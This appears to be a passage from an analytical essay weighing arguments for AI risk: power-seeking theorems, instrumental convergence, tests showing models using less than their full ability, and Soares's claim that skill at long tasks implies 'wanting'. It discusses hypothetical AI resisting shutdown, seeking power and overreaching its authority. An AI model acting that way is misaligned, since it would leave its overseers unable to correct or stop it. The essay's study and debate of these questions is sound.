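A maximizer survives in four of the six cases. For each set of values that leads it to the ghost, swapping the value of death with that of either fruit leads it to that fruit instead. The theorem extends this to any decision procedure that people can redirect in the same way by changing its settings. If every setting that leads to outcome A corresponds to $n$ separate settings that lead to outcomes in group B, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A. For example, one such procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1, so he survives under five of the six settings. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that always chooses the ghost, because it can't be redirected.

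The result refutes the claim that only maximizers can show such a tendency, but the tendency is weak. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also shows it, because two of them involve surviving. That procedure would do nothing to get around an obstacle, so calling it power-seeking uses the term loosely. The theorem also only counts settings, and this count, like the one in the counting argument for schemers, is poor evidence of what training will produce.

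Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind also fail to show that AI systems would seek power to the catastrophic degree the argument needs. Staying alive to reach a cherry falls far short of that. The fact that real systems don't maximize expected utility is no reason to dismiss instrumental convergence, since people don't maximize it either and often seek power. But without strict maximization, it is harder to argue that a slight advantage from taking over the world would outweigh all of a system's other goals.

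### "Tests show that it barely pursues goals"

Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 used less than their full ability on assigned tasks. This is only weak evidence that models won't try to take over, because they may put more effort into goals that nobody assigned. Customers also want full effort, so developers have a strong reason to train models to give it, and Menon and colleagues have already found less goal drift in newer models.

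The results are still evidence, but how much they should change someone's mind depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views, one of which is that capable models develop strong goals of their own. If weak test results had a 30% chance under that view and a 90% chance under the other, the person should lower the probability of the first view from 50% to 25%. But if the first view was that only models capable of *week-long* projects develop such goals, weak results in 2025 may have been just as likely under both views. In that case, the probability stays at 50%.

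Correcting this inference therefore leaves the argument as uncertain as it was before the tests. It also means that people who expect strong goals to appear later have to say what they expect, and when.

### Does skill at long tasks bring wanting with it?

Some people asked when those who had expected AI agents would admit that language models don't seem to want much. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2023) replies that the models of the time were also bad at long projects, and that the two are more or less the same fact.

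Soares uses "wanting" in a "behaviorist" sense, close to goal-directedness. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long projects require this kind of behaviour because they keep running into obstacles. If a project meets 40 obstacles, and each has a 5% chance of diverting the system to something else, the system will still be pursuing its original target at the end only 13% of the time. If the chance is 1% per obstacle, that rises to 67%. A system that reliably finishes long projects must therefore keep returning to its target.

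*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested AI agents on simple tasks designed to measure abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability task correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. But better models tend to do better at almost everything, so a high correlation doesn't show that adaptability makes them good at longer tasks. An agent could also adapt to finish an assigned task without having any goals beyond it.

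Soares also claims, with less argument, that the target a system learns to pursue need not be the one its developers trained it on. If it isn't, people who try to shut the system down become another obstacle for it to get around.

The main objection in the discussion of the essay is that "want" changes meaning between these steps. A model may be very good at answering "what would produce the most X?", adapt its answer to every obstacle, and still work just as well for Y if someone asks about that instead. It wants X only in the sense that its user asked for X, and the user can change that by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on a system having wants that people can't control or test. One defender of Soares replied that wanting is separate from *uncontrollable* wanting, and that the essay's title mentions only the first. This is a fair defence of the title, but it doesn't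 support the step to resisting shutdown.

A system can also achieve a long-term result without any part of it aiming at that result. One commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person rates the AI's work every hour by how promising it looks. The AI might aim only for a good next rating, yet the project could still reach its goal, much as a company can carry out a ten-year strategy with employees who think about this week. It is uncertain whether such a project could compete with an AI trained directly on six-month results, though that training would be very expensive because each result takes months to arrive.

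A critical review posted under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* accepts part of Soares's point. "Language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals by themselves" is good news to someone worried about AI risk and bad news to an investor, and companies are working to make it false. The review then lists three ways in which a system could be good at long projects without being a threat:

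- It could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough for this to win when the two conflict.
- It could want the long-term result in a way that doesn't make betraying people look attractive in new situations.
- People could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals alone, and stay involved in the decisions.

Soares argues against relying on the last of these. Nobody can write out a full plan for a long scientific project in advance, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. With ten experiments and three possible results for each, a complete plan would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, branches. So people following an oracle's plan will have to either run an AI that can respond to events or return to the oracle for every step. In the second case they still make the decisions, but they may not understand what they are approving.

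Other commenters asked for predictions that could prove Soares wrong. One of them gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. The same commenter was 85% confident that, if this happened, a system as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Another commenter replied that the disagreement was mostly about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody could yet define it precisely.

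Agents have since learned to finish projects that take people a week, so they now have the skill that Soares linked to wanting. They keep returning to their targets, as the first claim predicts. The second claim has much less support. In OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authority, the more capable model overreached less, although the test provides little evidence about goals that nobody assigned.

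Suppose a company tells its coding agent on Wednesday to abandon a job due on Friday. The message is an obstacle if the agent's target is a finished program, but if its target is to do what the company currently wants, the message is new information about that target, and the agent can meet it by stopping. Agents with either target could be equally skilled at week-long projects and equally persistent until Wednesday.
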